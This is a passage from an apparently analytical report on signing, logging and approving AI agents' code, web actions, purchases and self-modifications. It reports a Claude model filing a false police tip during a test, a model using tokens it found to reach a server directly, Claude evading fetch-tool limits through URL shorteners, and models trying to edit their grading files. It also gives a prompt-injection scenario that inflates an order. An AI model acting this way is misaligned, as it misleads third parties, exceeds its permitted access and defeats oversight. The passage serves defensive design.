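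At SLSA's first build level, this statement may be unsigned. At the second, a hosted platform signs it. At the third, the platform must also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the build steps, so that a malicious script in the project can't forge a statement. Platforms can sign with Sigstore.

SLSA build provenance doesn't identify who wrote the source code. A shop manager who wanted to know that would have to go from the package to the commit, from the commit to the Agent Trace record, and from there to the conversation. Each step depends on a different organisation or piece of software:

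| Record | Who could forge it | After rebasing or squashing | After later edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer | Anyone who can write the commit message | Usually survives rebasing, but survives squashing only if the new message includes it | Stays in the old commit |
| Agent Trace record | Anyone who can edit the records, unless the tool signs them | May point to a commit that is no longer in the history | Changed lines lead to the newer commit |
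| Signature with the agent's key | Anyone who can copy or use the key | Lost | Still valid for the old commit |
| Signed SLSA provenance | Anyone who controls the build platform or its key | Still valid for the old package, but its source commit may be hard to find | A new package needs a new statement |

### What projects require

Open-source projects disagree about whether AI use should be recorded in a project's permanent history. The Linux kernel has had three different rules on this in 2026.

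Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* still forbids AI agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line. This line is a plain-text trailer, not a digital signature. A contributor adds it to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's developers believe only a human can legally certify this. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI generated, add their own "Signed-off-by" line and take full responsibility.

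At first, contributors also had to add an "Assisted-by" trailer with the names of the agent and the model version. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons in a July message to the other developers. The trailer would let them find a model's commits if a court ruled against that model on copyright, or if it turned out to be prone to a certain type of security flaw. Corbet couldn't guess whether the trailer would ever prove useful for either purpose.

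Others wanted to drop the trailer. Jeff Layton argued that many people ignored the rule, that the trailers were free advertising for AI companies, and that nobody had a clear use for the information. Laurent Pinchart (2026) replied that the kernel's other guidelines still asked for disclosure, and wanted the document on AI assistants to mention this. Corbet reported that at least one maintainer was removing the trailers before applying patches. By September the developers had compromised, and the kernel documentation asked only for "Assisted-by: LLM".

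Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that about 30 leading developers met in Prague on 8 October and agreed to abandon the trailer. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet about using AI for fear of a backlash. One developer had pointed out earlier on the mailing list that maintainers can't prove undeclared use, so the rule penalises people who are honest about it. The requirement was gone from the documentation by 5 November.

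The proposal left the separate guidelines on generated content unchanged, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Those guidelines, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, still ask contributors to name their tools, provide the prompts or a summary of them, identify the affected parts and explain how they tested the code. Spelling corrections and simple renaming are exempt.

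Participants in the October meeting suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers will see it there, but someone reading the Git history years later may not. In LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blogger objects that nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI-generated code caused a defect. This is a loss for commits that would have had a trailer, but so few commits had one that developers could never have relied on a missing trailer as evidence of human work.

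Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers, also keeps disclosure of AI use out of the commit history. Contributors must disclose AI assistance but may not list an AI as a co-author or use an "assisted-by" trailer, according to a message to the kernel developers that quotes the news site LWN. In April 2024, the council of Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics.

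### How much code agents write

The kernel's trailers give one count of declared AI use. Corbet found them on 706 commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2, or about 5%. Linux Stans reports that LWN counted them on 1,884 of 18,533 commits for Linux 7.3, or 10%. At the Prague meeting, the maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that about 90% of contributors used language models. His guess was about people, some of whom may use AI for only a few of their commits. If AI did help with 90% of commits, contributors declared it in about one case in nine.

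Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 129,134 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents, including co-author trailers. They estimated that between 15.85% and 22.60% of the projects had adopted an agent. A project counts as an adopter even if people still write most of its code, so these figures don't measure the share of code that agents wrote.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, estimated undeclared use by training a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions. Given one human function and one AI function, the classifier rated the AI one as more likely to be AI-written 96% of the time. The researchers applied it to 80 million GitHub commits by 200,000 developers and estimated that by December 2024, AI was writing 30.1% of the Python functions from contributors in the United States and 11.7% of those from China.

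That score doesn't guarantee an accurate total. Suppose AI wrote 10% of a set of functions, and a classifier flags 80% of those and 5% of the human-written ones. It will flag 12.5% of the set, and a researcher who knows both rates can work back to the true 10%. If people then start to write more like AI and the false positive rate doubles to 10%, the classifier will flag 17%. A researcher who still assumes 5% will estimate that AI wrote 16% of the functions.

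The declared and estimated figures also measure different things. The classifier can detect a function that a programmer copied from a chatbot or accepted from autocomplete, neither of which normally leaves a trailer. Squashing commits can remove trailers, and some users turn them off. The classifier study covers only Python and ends before most of today's agents came into use, so its 30% estimate is weak evidence about 2026.

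Watermarks can't do much to show which lines an agent wrote, because code has low entropy and many commits change only a few lines. Even a clear detection wouldn't identify the agent, since all agents running on the same provider's models may share a key.

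## Signing the actions an agent takes

Git keeps a history of an agent's changes to code even if nobody signs them, but when an agent acts on somebody else's website, the site may keep little more than the message it received. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to have seen someone near the street named on the page. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

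The model was in an automated test in which it invented example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but not submitting forms in general. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several other cases from its tests and internal work, some on US government websites.

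Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police found the tip in the site's records after Anthropic told them about it. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the model left the name and contact fields empty. An officer who read the tip the next morning would therefore have had little to trace the sender with beyond a network address, if the site kept one. The tip was also too short, at about 35 words, for a reliable watermark test.

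If Anthropic had signed the web request and the site had checked the signature, the site could have identified the sender as an Anthropic test agent and rejected the tip immediately.

Anthropic had a better record of the tip than the police did. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) says the company found the tip in its own test logs, so the difficulty was noticing it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how large such a search can be. In an investigation of separate incidents, a first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set in which Claude had internet access. A broader search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, and its first stage selected 9.2 million for Claude to review.

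A separate log of outgoing form submissions, sorted by destination, would have been much shorter, and a police website would have stood out in it. The gateway that connects the tests to the internet could write this log without relying on the agent. This would probably have been the quickest way for Anthropic to find the tip, since it needs no cooperation from the police.

### A purchase with three signed objects

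For a purchase, the recipient also needs evidence that somebody allowed it. Say the returns report blames thin packaging, and the retailer asks its agent to order 500 padded boxes. At €0.72 each plus €15 for delivery, they cost €375. Three signed objects could document the order:

| Object | Signer | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | The retailer | ID; retailer's name; agent's public key; permitted action (buying packaging); limits (€400 in total, two named suppliers); start and end times; whether the agent may delegate further; where to check for revocation |
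| Request | The agent | Supplier's web address; hash of the order; hash of the delegation; times of signing and expiry; a nonce, which is a random number for one use only |
| Receipt | The supplier | Hash of the request; decision; order number; amount charged; time; position in the supplier's log |

The hashes connect the receipt to one request, and the request to one delegation. Before accepting the order, the supplier's software goes through these steps:

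1. Check the signature on the delegation with the retailer's public key, which the supplier already has on file.
2. Confirm that the delegation is in force and the retailer hasn't revoked it.
3. Check the signature on the request with the agent's public key, which it takes from the delegation.
4. Hash the order, compare the result with the hash in the request, and compare the order with the limits.
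5. Confirm that the request is addressed to this supplier, hasn't expired and has a new nonce.
6. Log the request and the decision, accept the order and return a signed receipt.

The fifth step prevents replay. Without it, anyone who intercepted this request could order another 500 boxes by sending it again, because a copy of a signed request also has a valid signature. The supplier has to remember each nonce until its request expires. If 20 requests arrive every second, the supplier has to store 6,000 nonces with a five-minute expiry, or 1.7 million with a one-day expiry. Suppliers with several servers need a shared list, because two servers would otherwise both accept copies sent to them at the same moment.

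An agent may also repeat an order for honest reasons. If the connection drops just after the supplier accepts the order, the agent won't know whether it went through and may send it again with a new nonce. The order should therefore include a number that the agent chooses and keeps when it resends the order. If the supplier sees that number again, it can return the original receipt without sending more boxes.

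None of these checks can stop the agent from spending more than €400 in total. Each supplier sees only its own orders, so the agent could spend €375 with each of the two, or €750 in total. A limit on total spending only works if one party, such as the retailer's bank or a payment service, sees every purchase.

If the retailer later disputes the charge, the useful evidence depends on the complaint:

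| The retailer's complaint | Evidence |
|---|---|
| It wanted 50 boxes | The order that matches the hash the agent signed |
| It was overcharged | The amounts in the signed order and the receipt |
| It had already withdrawn permission | A time-stamped revocation and a time stamp on the receipt |
| It paid twice | The agent's order number in both requests |
| The boxes never arrived | Delivery records, since the three signed objects can't help |

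If the signed order is for 500 boxes, the supplier can show that it acted on a valid request within the stated limits. The retailer would have to check the agent's own logs to find out where the 500 came from. Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents, so who bears the cost depends on contracts and ordinary law, not on the records alone.

### Delegation chains

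The retailer's agent might pass the job to a purchasing agent run by another company. If the delegation allows this, the first agent signs a second delegation that limits the purchasing agent, perhaps to spending up to €380 with one supplier within one hour. The supplier then has to check both delegations, and revoking the first must also cancel the second.

If Pᵢ is the set of actions that delegation i permits, a valid chain of n delegations requires

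Pₙ ⊆ … ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁

Each set has to fit inside the one before it. A second delegation for €1,000 would break the chain, because the first agent can't give away authority it doesn't have. Budgets also need a running total, or the agent could give €380 to each of ten purchasing agents. In Zhang's Right to History, the logging system for personal computers mentioned earlier, the permissions and budget an agent passes on must fit within what remains of its own, and only people can create new agents.

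Common standards don't yet support chains of delegation well. Otsuka and colleagues judged that OAuth 2.0, which many websites use to let one service act for a user on another, handles a single delegation well but lacks support for longer chains. An OAuth extension from 2020 can list earlier agents in a chain, but only for information; services must base access decisions on the current agent. A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, supports signing an agent's description of itself but leaves authorization to other protocols.

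### Signed web requests

HTTP Message Signatures, which the internet standards body IETF published in February 2024, can sign the agent's request to the supplier. The agent's software lists selected parts of the request, such as the web address and a hash of the body, adds the time and the key's ID, and signs the list. It can also include an expiry time and a nonce (a random value used only once). Signing only selected parts lets servers along the way make legitimate changes to the rest without invalidating the signature, but it also leaves the rest unprotected.

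Web Bot Auth is a proposal to identify crawlers and agents with these signatures. The operator publishes its public keys at a standard address on its website, and each request can include a link to them. The receiving site can then fetch the key, check the signature and identify the operator's domain. Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers many websites, began accepting these signatures in 2025, and OpenAI used HTTP Message Signatures for its ChatGPT agent. An IETF working group took up the subject the same year, but the drafts may still change.

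The draft's minimum requirements identify the operator more reliably than they protect the message. A signature can cover only the destination site's name, the key's ID, and the times when the signature becomes valid and expires. Such a signature on the Philadelphia tip would have pointed to Anthropic. But anyone who intercepted the signature could have attached it to a different tip to the same site until it expired, unless the site also required a nonce. Signing a hash of the body as well would tie the signature to the text.

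Web Bot Auth identifies an operator, which may have millions of customers. Companies can identify individual programs on their own systems with SPIFFE, which gives each running process a short-lived credential after checking its properties. Otsuka and colleagues consider SPIFFE ready for production, but it doesn't cover what the process is allowed to do. They also examined AIMS, an individual's draft that tries to combine the existing standards for agents. Its security sections were still unfinished in April 2026.

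### Payment mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations. It turns permission to buy something into signed objects called mandates. The first version had three:

- An intent mandate records what the user wants and can list acceptable merchants and products, whether the purchase must be refundable, and when the permission expires.
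- A cart mandate contains the exact items and price. The merchant signs it first, which commits it to the offer, and the user then approves it.
- A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

If someone at the retailer approves the €375 cart, there is little room to dispute what they agreed to. If the agent buys the boxes overnight, when nobody is there to approve the cart, it has to rely on the intent mandate, which includes a description in ordinary language. A signature on "strong boxes for glassware" proves that the retailer approved those words, but the retailer and the supplier could still disagree about whether the boxes are strong enough.

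*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed credentials for a wider range of tasks. The design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for logging in. One token identifies the user, a second describes the agent, and a third refers to both and sets out what the agent may do and for how long. The paper also suggested translating plain-language instructions into access rules that software can enforce and people can inspect. The retailer might write "buy packaging for less than €400" and then check that the rules contain the right amount and suppliers, because a service will enforce them even if they differ from what the retailer meant.

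### The case for agent identifiers, and privacy

In their 2024 paper *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed more broadly that each instance of an AI system, such as a particular chat session, should have an identifier. The people it deals with could use the identifier to look up information such as safety certifications or past incidents involving similar systems. Investigators could also use it to find out whom to question, and anyone affected by a malfunctioning agent could find out whom to ask to shut it down. They thought identifiers were most justified for systems that can have a large effect on the world, for example by making financial transactions or contacting people. The Philadelphia tip fits this description because it included a request for the police to get in touch.

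A permanent identifier would also let companies track the retailer. If the agent used the same one everywhere, a supplier and a market research firm could combine their records and work out what the retailer was planning to sell. Using a different identifier for each site would prevent this, as long as the operator kept a private list of which identifiers belonged to which customer. An investigator would then need the operator's help to identify the retailer, and thieves would have a reason to steal the list.

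Delegations can also reveal too much. A supplier that sees a €400 limit knows it could raise its €375 price by €25. The retailer's bank could check the limit instead, or the agent could use a zero-knowledge proof to show only that the price is within the limit.

Identifiers could also make websites less open. If sites rejected agents that weren't on a list of approved operators, whoever ran the list would have considerable power over new companies and people who run their own software. A missing identifier also wouldn't prove that a request came from a person. A police tip line could require every visitor to prove they were human, but it might then lose anonymous witnesses, which would probably do more harm than an occasional false tip.

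### Recording an action before it happens

A signed request shows what the supplier received, but the retailer also needs a reliable record of what its agent did. Zhang built Right to History around PunkGo, a program that checks each action an agent submits against the agent's permissions and budget. If the action passes, PunkGo adds it to a Merkle log and returns a receipt with the event's ID, log position and hash. The log entry records who acted, the type of action, its target, its details and the time.

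This took between 0.7 and 1.3 milliseconds for a typical action on a desktop computer, and PunkGo could handle about 400 actions per second. In a log of 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof was 448 bytes long and took about 19 milliseconds to produce. That is fast enough for one person's agents, but PunkGo loads every hash in the log to produce a proof, which made a test with 100,000 entries impractical.

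PunkGo's record has two important gaps. Agents run programs outside PunkGo and report the results afterwards, and PunkGo checks the format of these reports but not whether they are true. It also doesn't log actions that it rejects. In one test, the log included 15 permitted actions but none of the five forbidden ones. Zhang argues that budgets discourage agents from probing their limits and says that logging rejections could be an option. Logging them would be a better default, because investigators will often want to know what an agent tried to do.

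Arslan (2026), in *Janus*, puts the record before the action. An agent might crash after paying for the boxes but before writing its log entry, or a malicious instruction might make it skip the entry. Janus holds each sensitive action until the evidence for it is safely on disk:

1. The agent proposes an action, and Janus records the proposal.
2. If the rules require a person's approval or another program's check, Janus records the answer.
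3. Janus decides using only what is in the log, and records the decision.
4. If the decision is yes, Janus releases the action.

An auditor with the log and one public key can repeat every decision without rerunning the language model. Verifying a log of 100 million events took 254.5 seconds, or about 390,000 events per second. Arslan tested the system by killing its processes 225 times at various points.

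Janus enforces the order only when it passes calls on to the agent's tools itself. Developers can also connect to it through a software library, but then they have to trust the agent's program to wait for permission. Waiting also means that a full disk could stop the agent from working. A system called NovaFabric makes the opposite choice, on the principle that recording must never stall the agent. Waiting seems worth it for a payment, but when an agent is only reading a public web page, a missing log entry may be the lesser problem.

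Arslan compared a lending agent with and without Janus, using one model and 50 loan applications he wrote himself. When the model's prompt included the lending limit, neither version paid any loans declared above it. When only Janus had the limit, and the prompt made the unit of the amounts clear, the model approved six loans above the limit. The agent paid all six without Janus and none with it. Arslan acknowledges that this follows from the design, since a simple program compared each amount with the limit. Janus's contribution was a record that lets an auditor confirm each refusal.

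A stress test replaced the model with a program that approved everything. Janus still blocked every loan with a declared amount above the limit, 20 in one run and 21 in another. But it paid four loans in the first run and three in the second whose declared amounts understated the actual requests. If a model reads a request for 40,000 as 4,000, Janus will check and record 4,000.

Arslan also found a serious flaw in Janus while designing the experiment. Janus had tied each human approval to an attempt at a step rather than to the exact proposal, so an approval for 100 could count towards a payment of 1,000,000. Janus had passed its own audit because the audit checked each decision separately. Arslan also found five ways around the first fix. The retailer's delegation would have a similar flaw if someone approved "the packaging order" without approving a hash of its contents.

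### Proofs that an action follows a rule

Janus's auditor checks a decision by repeating it. The agent could instead attach a validity certificate, a formal proof that the action satisfies a rule, and the supplier or a gateway would check the proof before letting the action through. The idea goes back at least to proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in 1997. A program came with a proof that it was safe to run, and the recipient could check the proof with a small proof checker instead of trusting the program's author.

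For the boxes, the rule might be

amount + already spent ≤ 400, and supplier ∈ {A, B}

Software can check this directly, so a proof would add nothing. Proofs are more useful when checking a rule from scratch is slow. If the agent submits its Python script to run on the retailer's server, the rule might be that no input can make the script write outside one folder. Finding a proof of this could take hours, but checking the proof usually takes much less time. Zero-knowledge proofs are also useful when the rule depends on private data, such as the retailer's other purchases.

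The rule has to be precise enough for a computer to check. Anthropic's instruction against submitting "anything destructive" was too vague, because someone first has to decide what counts as destructive. A rule that the agent may read pages but not submit forms would have stopped the Philadelphia tip, along with many harmless actions. A proof also depends on the facts given to it. If the formula uses €375 but the order is for €3,750, the proof can be correct and still permit the wrong purchase.

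### Injected instructions, shared keys and unlogged channels

The hardest attacks to detect leave every signature valid. A supplier's product page might contain hidden instructions for agents to order 500 boxes, whatever their customers asked for. The agent reads the page, changes its order from 50 to 500 and signs the request with its own key. The order is within the retailer's limits, so the supplier's checks all succeed. The €400 limit caps the loss, and the retailer might discover the cause if it kept a copy of the pages the agent read.

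The reason for an action can be uncertain even with a complete transcript. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic thinks Claude was probably just producing example content when it sent the police tip, and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though Anthropic says its view of these cases may change. A signature would have identified the sender but would not have helped determine why Claude sent the tip.

Shared keys make permissions as well as logs less precise, because a delegation meant for one of the retailer's agents works for any other agent that signs with the same key. Access tokens are even easier to misuse if anyone with a copy can use them. In another case in Anthropic's report, Claude Mythos 5 found working tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the server behind it. A log that identified users only by their tokens would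 have attributed those requests to the map. The server could prevent this by also requiring a signature from a key that isn't in the settings file.

An agent can also act through a channel that nobody logs. Anthropic found Claude using URL shortening services, which replace a long web address with a short one, to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. A log that recorded only the first address would show the shortening service but not the destination. The retailer can look for such gaps by matching its suppliers' receipts with the agent's log. A receipt without a matching entry would reveal an unlogged purchase, but only if the retailer thought to ask that supplier.

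## Signing the changes an agent makes to itself

If the retailer's agent signs its orders with the same key in June and in December, a supplier will treat it as the same agent. But by December it may have rewritten its instructions, saved hundreds of notes about suppliers and added a tool for comparing prices. These changes, called self-modification, don't alter the key, so the retailer needs a separate record of what the agent consisted of when it placed each order, and of who allowed the changes.

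### What an agent can change

Some parts of an agent are much easier to compare than others:

| Part | What to hash | What a comparison of two versions shows |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | The text | Every changed word |
| Memory | Each entry, and the list of entries | What the agent added or removed, but not which entries it will look up later |
| Skills (instructions and code that the agent loads for certain tasks) | Every file in the skill's folder | Changed instructions and code |
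| Tools | The code, or only the public description if the code is secret | Changed code, or only a changed description |
| The agent's own program | The code and the libraries it uses | Every changed line, though not always its effect |
| Model weights | The weight files | Only whether they are identical |

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) also covers permissions, stored passwords, unfinished tasks and the conditions that make an agent act unprompted. A stored password can keep working long after the user meant it to expire. The paper reviews 435 works on such agents and finds more research on storing and retrieving this information than on controlling or undoing changes to it.

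Hashes are useful for comparison only if harmless differences don't affect them. Two settings files can have different hashes just because they list the same settings in a different order, so the software should put each file into a standard form before hashing it.

### An agent that rewrote its own program

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent improve its own program over 80 rounds. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the researchers tested the changes instead.

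The first version had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picked an earlier version, which analyzed its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The system then tested the modified version and kept it if it could still edit code. The score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The underlying model never changed, so the gain came from changes to the program around it, such as better editing tools and a way to review its own solutions.

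The system kept an archive of the versions, and the agents changed their own code but didn't change the archive or the process that picked which version to modify next. This separation would make such an archive useful as a record, because a version can't give itself a better score or a different parent. But Zhang and colleagues left it to future work to let the agents modify the selection process too. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, already let the agent edit its own procedure for making changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another system, Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a task. This leaves no natural pause for approving the changes.

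An experiment in *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) shows why the agent should not have access to the records. The researchers gave two small open-weight models programming tasks and kept telling them that their solutions were failing. The models tried to edit the file that graded their work in 27% and 31% of runs overall, and each did so in all 12 runs of its worst task. None of these attempts produced a passing grade, but a more capable model might have succeeded.

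### From a signed release to a rollback

The first record is a signed release, which lists the hashes of the agent's parts at the time the retailer first installs it. Red Hat's signed agent card could be one item on this list. The Sigstore signature described earlier shows which build produced the card. When the agent runs, a second check confirms that the card belongs to the program presenting it. The second check alone would miss a card that someone had replaced in storage, because the program would still be genuine. Neither check proves that the agent has the skills listed on its card. The card only describes the agent, so the retailer also has to sign the instructions, skills and code.

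After that, each change goes through the same steps:

1. The agent writes the new version in a separate folder and leaves the live file alone.
2. Its software records the hash of the version it started from (the parent), the hash of the new version, the exact differences and the reason for the change.
3. A separate program tests the new version with tests that the agent can't edit.
4. An approver reads the differences and the test results, and accepts or rejects the change.
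5. The approver's software signs the whole record, including both hashes, so that nobody can reuse the approval for a different text.
6. A log outside the agent's control stores the signed record.
7. Whenever the agent starts, a program called a loader checks its files against the latest approved records before the agent reads them.
8. To undo a change, the approver signs a new record that restores the earlier text.

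The agent must not be able to edit the loader, or it could remove the checks. The retailer could first run the loader in audit mode, which Red Hat offers for its own checks. In this mode, the loader logs every failure but blocks nothing, so the retailer can fix missing signatures before they stop the agent from working.

### Four versions of an instruction file

The toy hash from the log example, which takes remainders after division by 33, can show how the loader works. Each record builds on its parent's hash and uses a number to stand for the new text.

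| Version | Instructions | Calculation | Record hash | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Ask before spending more than €100" | 7 × 0 + 8 | 8 | Retailer |
| 2 | Adds "Check figures against the sales database" | 7 × 8 + 21 | 11 | Agent, retailer |
| 3 | Changes €100 to €400 | 7 × 11 + 27 | 5 | Agent |
| 4 | Version 2 plus "Check delivery times before ordering" | 7 × 11 + 17 | 28 | Agent, retailer |

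Version 3 is unauthorised. The file matches its record, the parent is the latest approved version, and the agent's signature is genuine, but the check for the retailer's signature fails, so the loader starts the agent with version 2. The agent couldn't pass this check by copying the retailer's signature from version 2, because that signature covers the hash 11 and this record's hash is 5. If the agent had edited the live file without making a record, the loader would have found that the file's hash matched no approved version.

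The agent has to build version 4 on version 2. If it added the sentence about delivery times to version 3 instead, a comparison with version 3 would show only that harmless sentence, and the approver might approve the €400 limit without noticing it. The loader would reject this version 4 because its parent, version 3, has no approval. The approver's software should also show the differences from the last approved version, which would include both changes.

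Someone could also put version 1 back after the retailer has approved version 4. Version 1 has a genuine signature and a matching hash, so the loader can reject it only if it can check that the latest approved record is number 28. It could get this number from the outside log or from a hardware counter that can't go down. If neither is available, the retailer has to choose between stopping the agent and risking running an old version.

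A deliberate return to version 1 gets its own record, version 5, with 28 as its parent and a hash of 6 (7 × 28 + 8 leaves a remainder of 6). Restoring the file may not restore the behaviour. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a case where reverting the visible file did not return an agent to its original behaviour. If version 3 had run for a week, the agent might have saved notes about orders of €300 that went well, and it would still have them. The retailer may therefore need to restore the memory and skills from the same date as well. Even that would not cancel an email the agent had already sent. Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the life cycle of an agent's stored information.

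### Who should approve and sign

If the agent's key is safe, its signature shows that a change came through the agent's software, not from an employee editing the file by hand. The signature is useful for attribution but doesn't authorise the change, because the agent is the one requesting it. Hidden instructions on a web page could cause the agent to raise its own spending limit, and it would sign that change with the same key.

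*Who Watches the Agent That Rewrites Itself?*, a blog post by a self-described AI agent called The Nexus Guard, suggests that agents sign their identity files after the operator approves a change. The post promotes the agent's own identity protocol. Someone who sees only the agent's signature has to trust the agent's claim that the operator approved. If the operator also signs, that person can check the approval directly. The operator's signature alone would be enough to authorise the change, but the record of who proposed it would be unsigned.

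Asking a person to sign every change soon becomes impractical. At 30 changes a day and two minutes each, the approver would need an hour a day and would probably start accepting changes unread, which The Nexus Guard calls "approval theater". A separate service, with a key the agent can't reach, could sign routine changes under fixed rules. If it handled 28 of the 30, the approver would have only two to read. The service's signature shows that a change met the rules, so the operator has to write sensible rules and keep the agent from editing them.

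For the retailer, I would combine all three. The agent would sign every proposal, the service would sign new memory entries and stricter limits, and a person would sign anything that gives the agent more money, data or tools.

A signature can't show that the approver understood the change, and an approver who looks only at test scores may miss most of its effects. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude's work on 49 programming tasks with and without added skills. The share of tasks solved hardly changed, but a step-by-step comparison found 522 places where a skill had affected the agent's behaviour.

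Even an approver who understands each change can lose track of their combined effect. If the agent asks for a 10% higher spending limit 15 times and the approver agrees each time, the limit rises from €100 to €418. The retailer can guard against this by regularly comparing the agent's current version with the last one that somebody reviewed in full, and by rerunning the tests from the original release.

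### Governed Individuation

Qin and colleagues avoid most approvals by freezing only what the agent may do. In their design, from July 2026, the operator writes down the agent's purpose, its forbidden actions and the most authority it may ever use. The hash of this document serves as the agent's identity, and anyone can recompute it when the agent starts. The hash doesn't cover memory, skills, tool versions or weights, so these can change freely.

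A gate then checks every action by its effects, whatever the agent calls it. In the simplest version, it allows an action if

E ⊆ C

where E is the set of effects the action could have and C is the set the operator permits. If the agent labels a script "update report" but the script edits the permissions file, the gate refuses it. Combinations count too. Reading a password file and sending data over the internet may each be allowed, but doing one after the other could leak the password. The gate treats that flow of data as a separate effect, which C would also have to include.

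The agent can tighten its own limits without a signature. It can loosen them only if the operator signs the old hash, the old and new permissions, the reason for the change, the time and a single-use number. Swapping one permission for another counts as loosening.

Qin and colleagues proved that if the parts that learn can't write to the permissions, the signature store or the gate, then

Pr(the agent ever exceeds its ceiling) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃

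Here δ₁ is the chance that the gate overlooks an effect, δ₂ the chance that something bypasses the gate's software, and δ₃ the chance that someone substitutes a different permissions document behind the same hash. The formula doesn't depend on anything the agent learns. An agent with badly mistaken ideas may waste time on actions the gate refuses, but it gains no authority.

The guarantee therefore depends heavily on δ₁. The researchers tested four gates with 32 disguised attempts at forbidden actions, such as reading a secret or changing a log:

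| How the gate judged an action | Attempts it missed |
|---|---|
| By its name or stated purpose | 24 of 32 |
| By searching for forbidden words | 16 of 32 |
| By working out which file it would affect | 8 of 32 |
| By also watching which files it opened while running | 0 of 32 |

This is a small test, and the gate's designers chose the disguises. The best gate monitored only files opened within a single process, so it would need to be extended to cover other programs the agent starts. Qin and colleagues don't claim to have a reliable gate for unrestricted actions, for which no general method can judge every effect in advance.

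In the programming experiment, the gate blocked every attempt to edit the grading file, as it was built to do. On one task, a model found an honest solution in all 12 runs with the gate and in 9 of 12 without it. On its worst task, each model found no honest solution with or without the gate.

The frozen hash is good evidence of the agent's limits, but it shows little about how the agent has changed. The retailer's agent could have the same hash in June and December despite new skills and thousands of new memories. To explain why the agent ordered 500 boxes, the retailer would still need the records of those changes.

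### Capability-context separation

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, March 2026) requires approval for changes to tools as well. Its design separates an agent's capabilities from its context. Capabilities are the model, the tools and their permissions, which rarely change and determine what the agent can do. The conversation, memory and user preferences make up the context, which changes constantly and influences what the agent chooses to do.

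The agent's certificate contains a hash of its tool list, which includes each tool's name, version, code hash and permissions. Whenever the agent asks to use a credential, software hashes the current list and compares the result with the hash in the certificate. If the agent has added a web browser from a plugin store, the hashes differ. The credential then won't work until a person or organisation issues a new certificate, whereas an ordinary certificate would have stayed valid.

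The threat model assumes an attacker who can control the network, take over several agents, create new ones and tamper with tools, but can't take over the people and organisations that issue certificates or break the cryptography.

Zhou tried seven attacks on a group of five agents running on Claude models, including an added tool and a tool with replaced code. The system detected all seven, while OAuth and ordinary activity logs detected none. It raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs, which puts the true rate below about 3.3% with 95% confidence. The attacks broke rules that the system was designed to check, so the test shows that the checks work but is weaker evidence of how they would perform against an attacker who looks for ways around them. The checks and logging added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about a minute.

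Reissuing certificates is probably the larger burden. Ten tools updated weekly would need about 520 new certificates a year. Zhou suggests approving a range of versions in advance and renewing certificates automatically. This would save work, but it could let in unreviewed code changes, which the hash was meant to prevent.

The hash also misses some changes. For a closed-source tool, it covers only the public description, so the supplier can change the code without changing the hash. If a tool can run any program, the hash stays the same whatever program the agent writes. A malicious note in the agent's memory doesn't affect the certificate.

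If the retailer's agent adds a price-comparison tool, Governed Individuation lets the agent use it immediately and relies on the gate to catch anything harmful. Zhou's system disables the agent's credentials first. This is slower, but a supplier can rely on it more easily, because suppliers can check a certificate but can't inspect the retailer's gate. The retailer could use both, the certificate for outsiders and the gate for its own protection.

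### Skill histories

A skill can combine instructions with code, and *SkillAudit* (2026) notes that developers lack a principled way to judge whether one is worth enabling. Huang and Huang (2025), in *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs*, propose that a program turn the successful steps from an agent's completed task into a candidate skill with stated inputs and outputs. A separate verifier would then run the candidate on new tasks and add it to the agent's skill library only if it passes.

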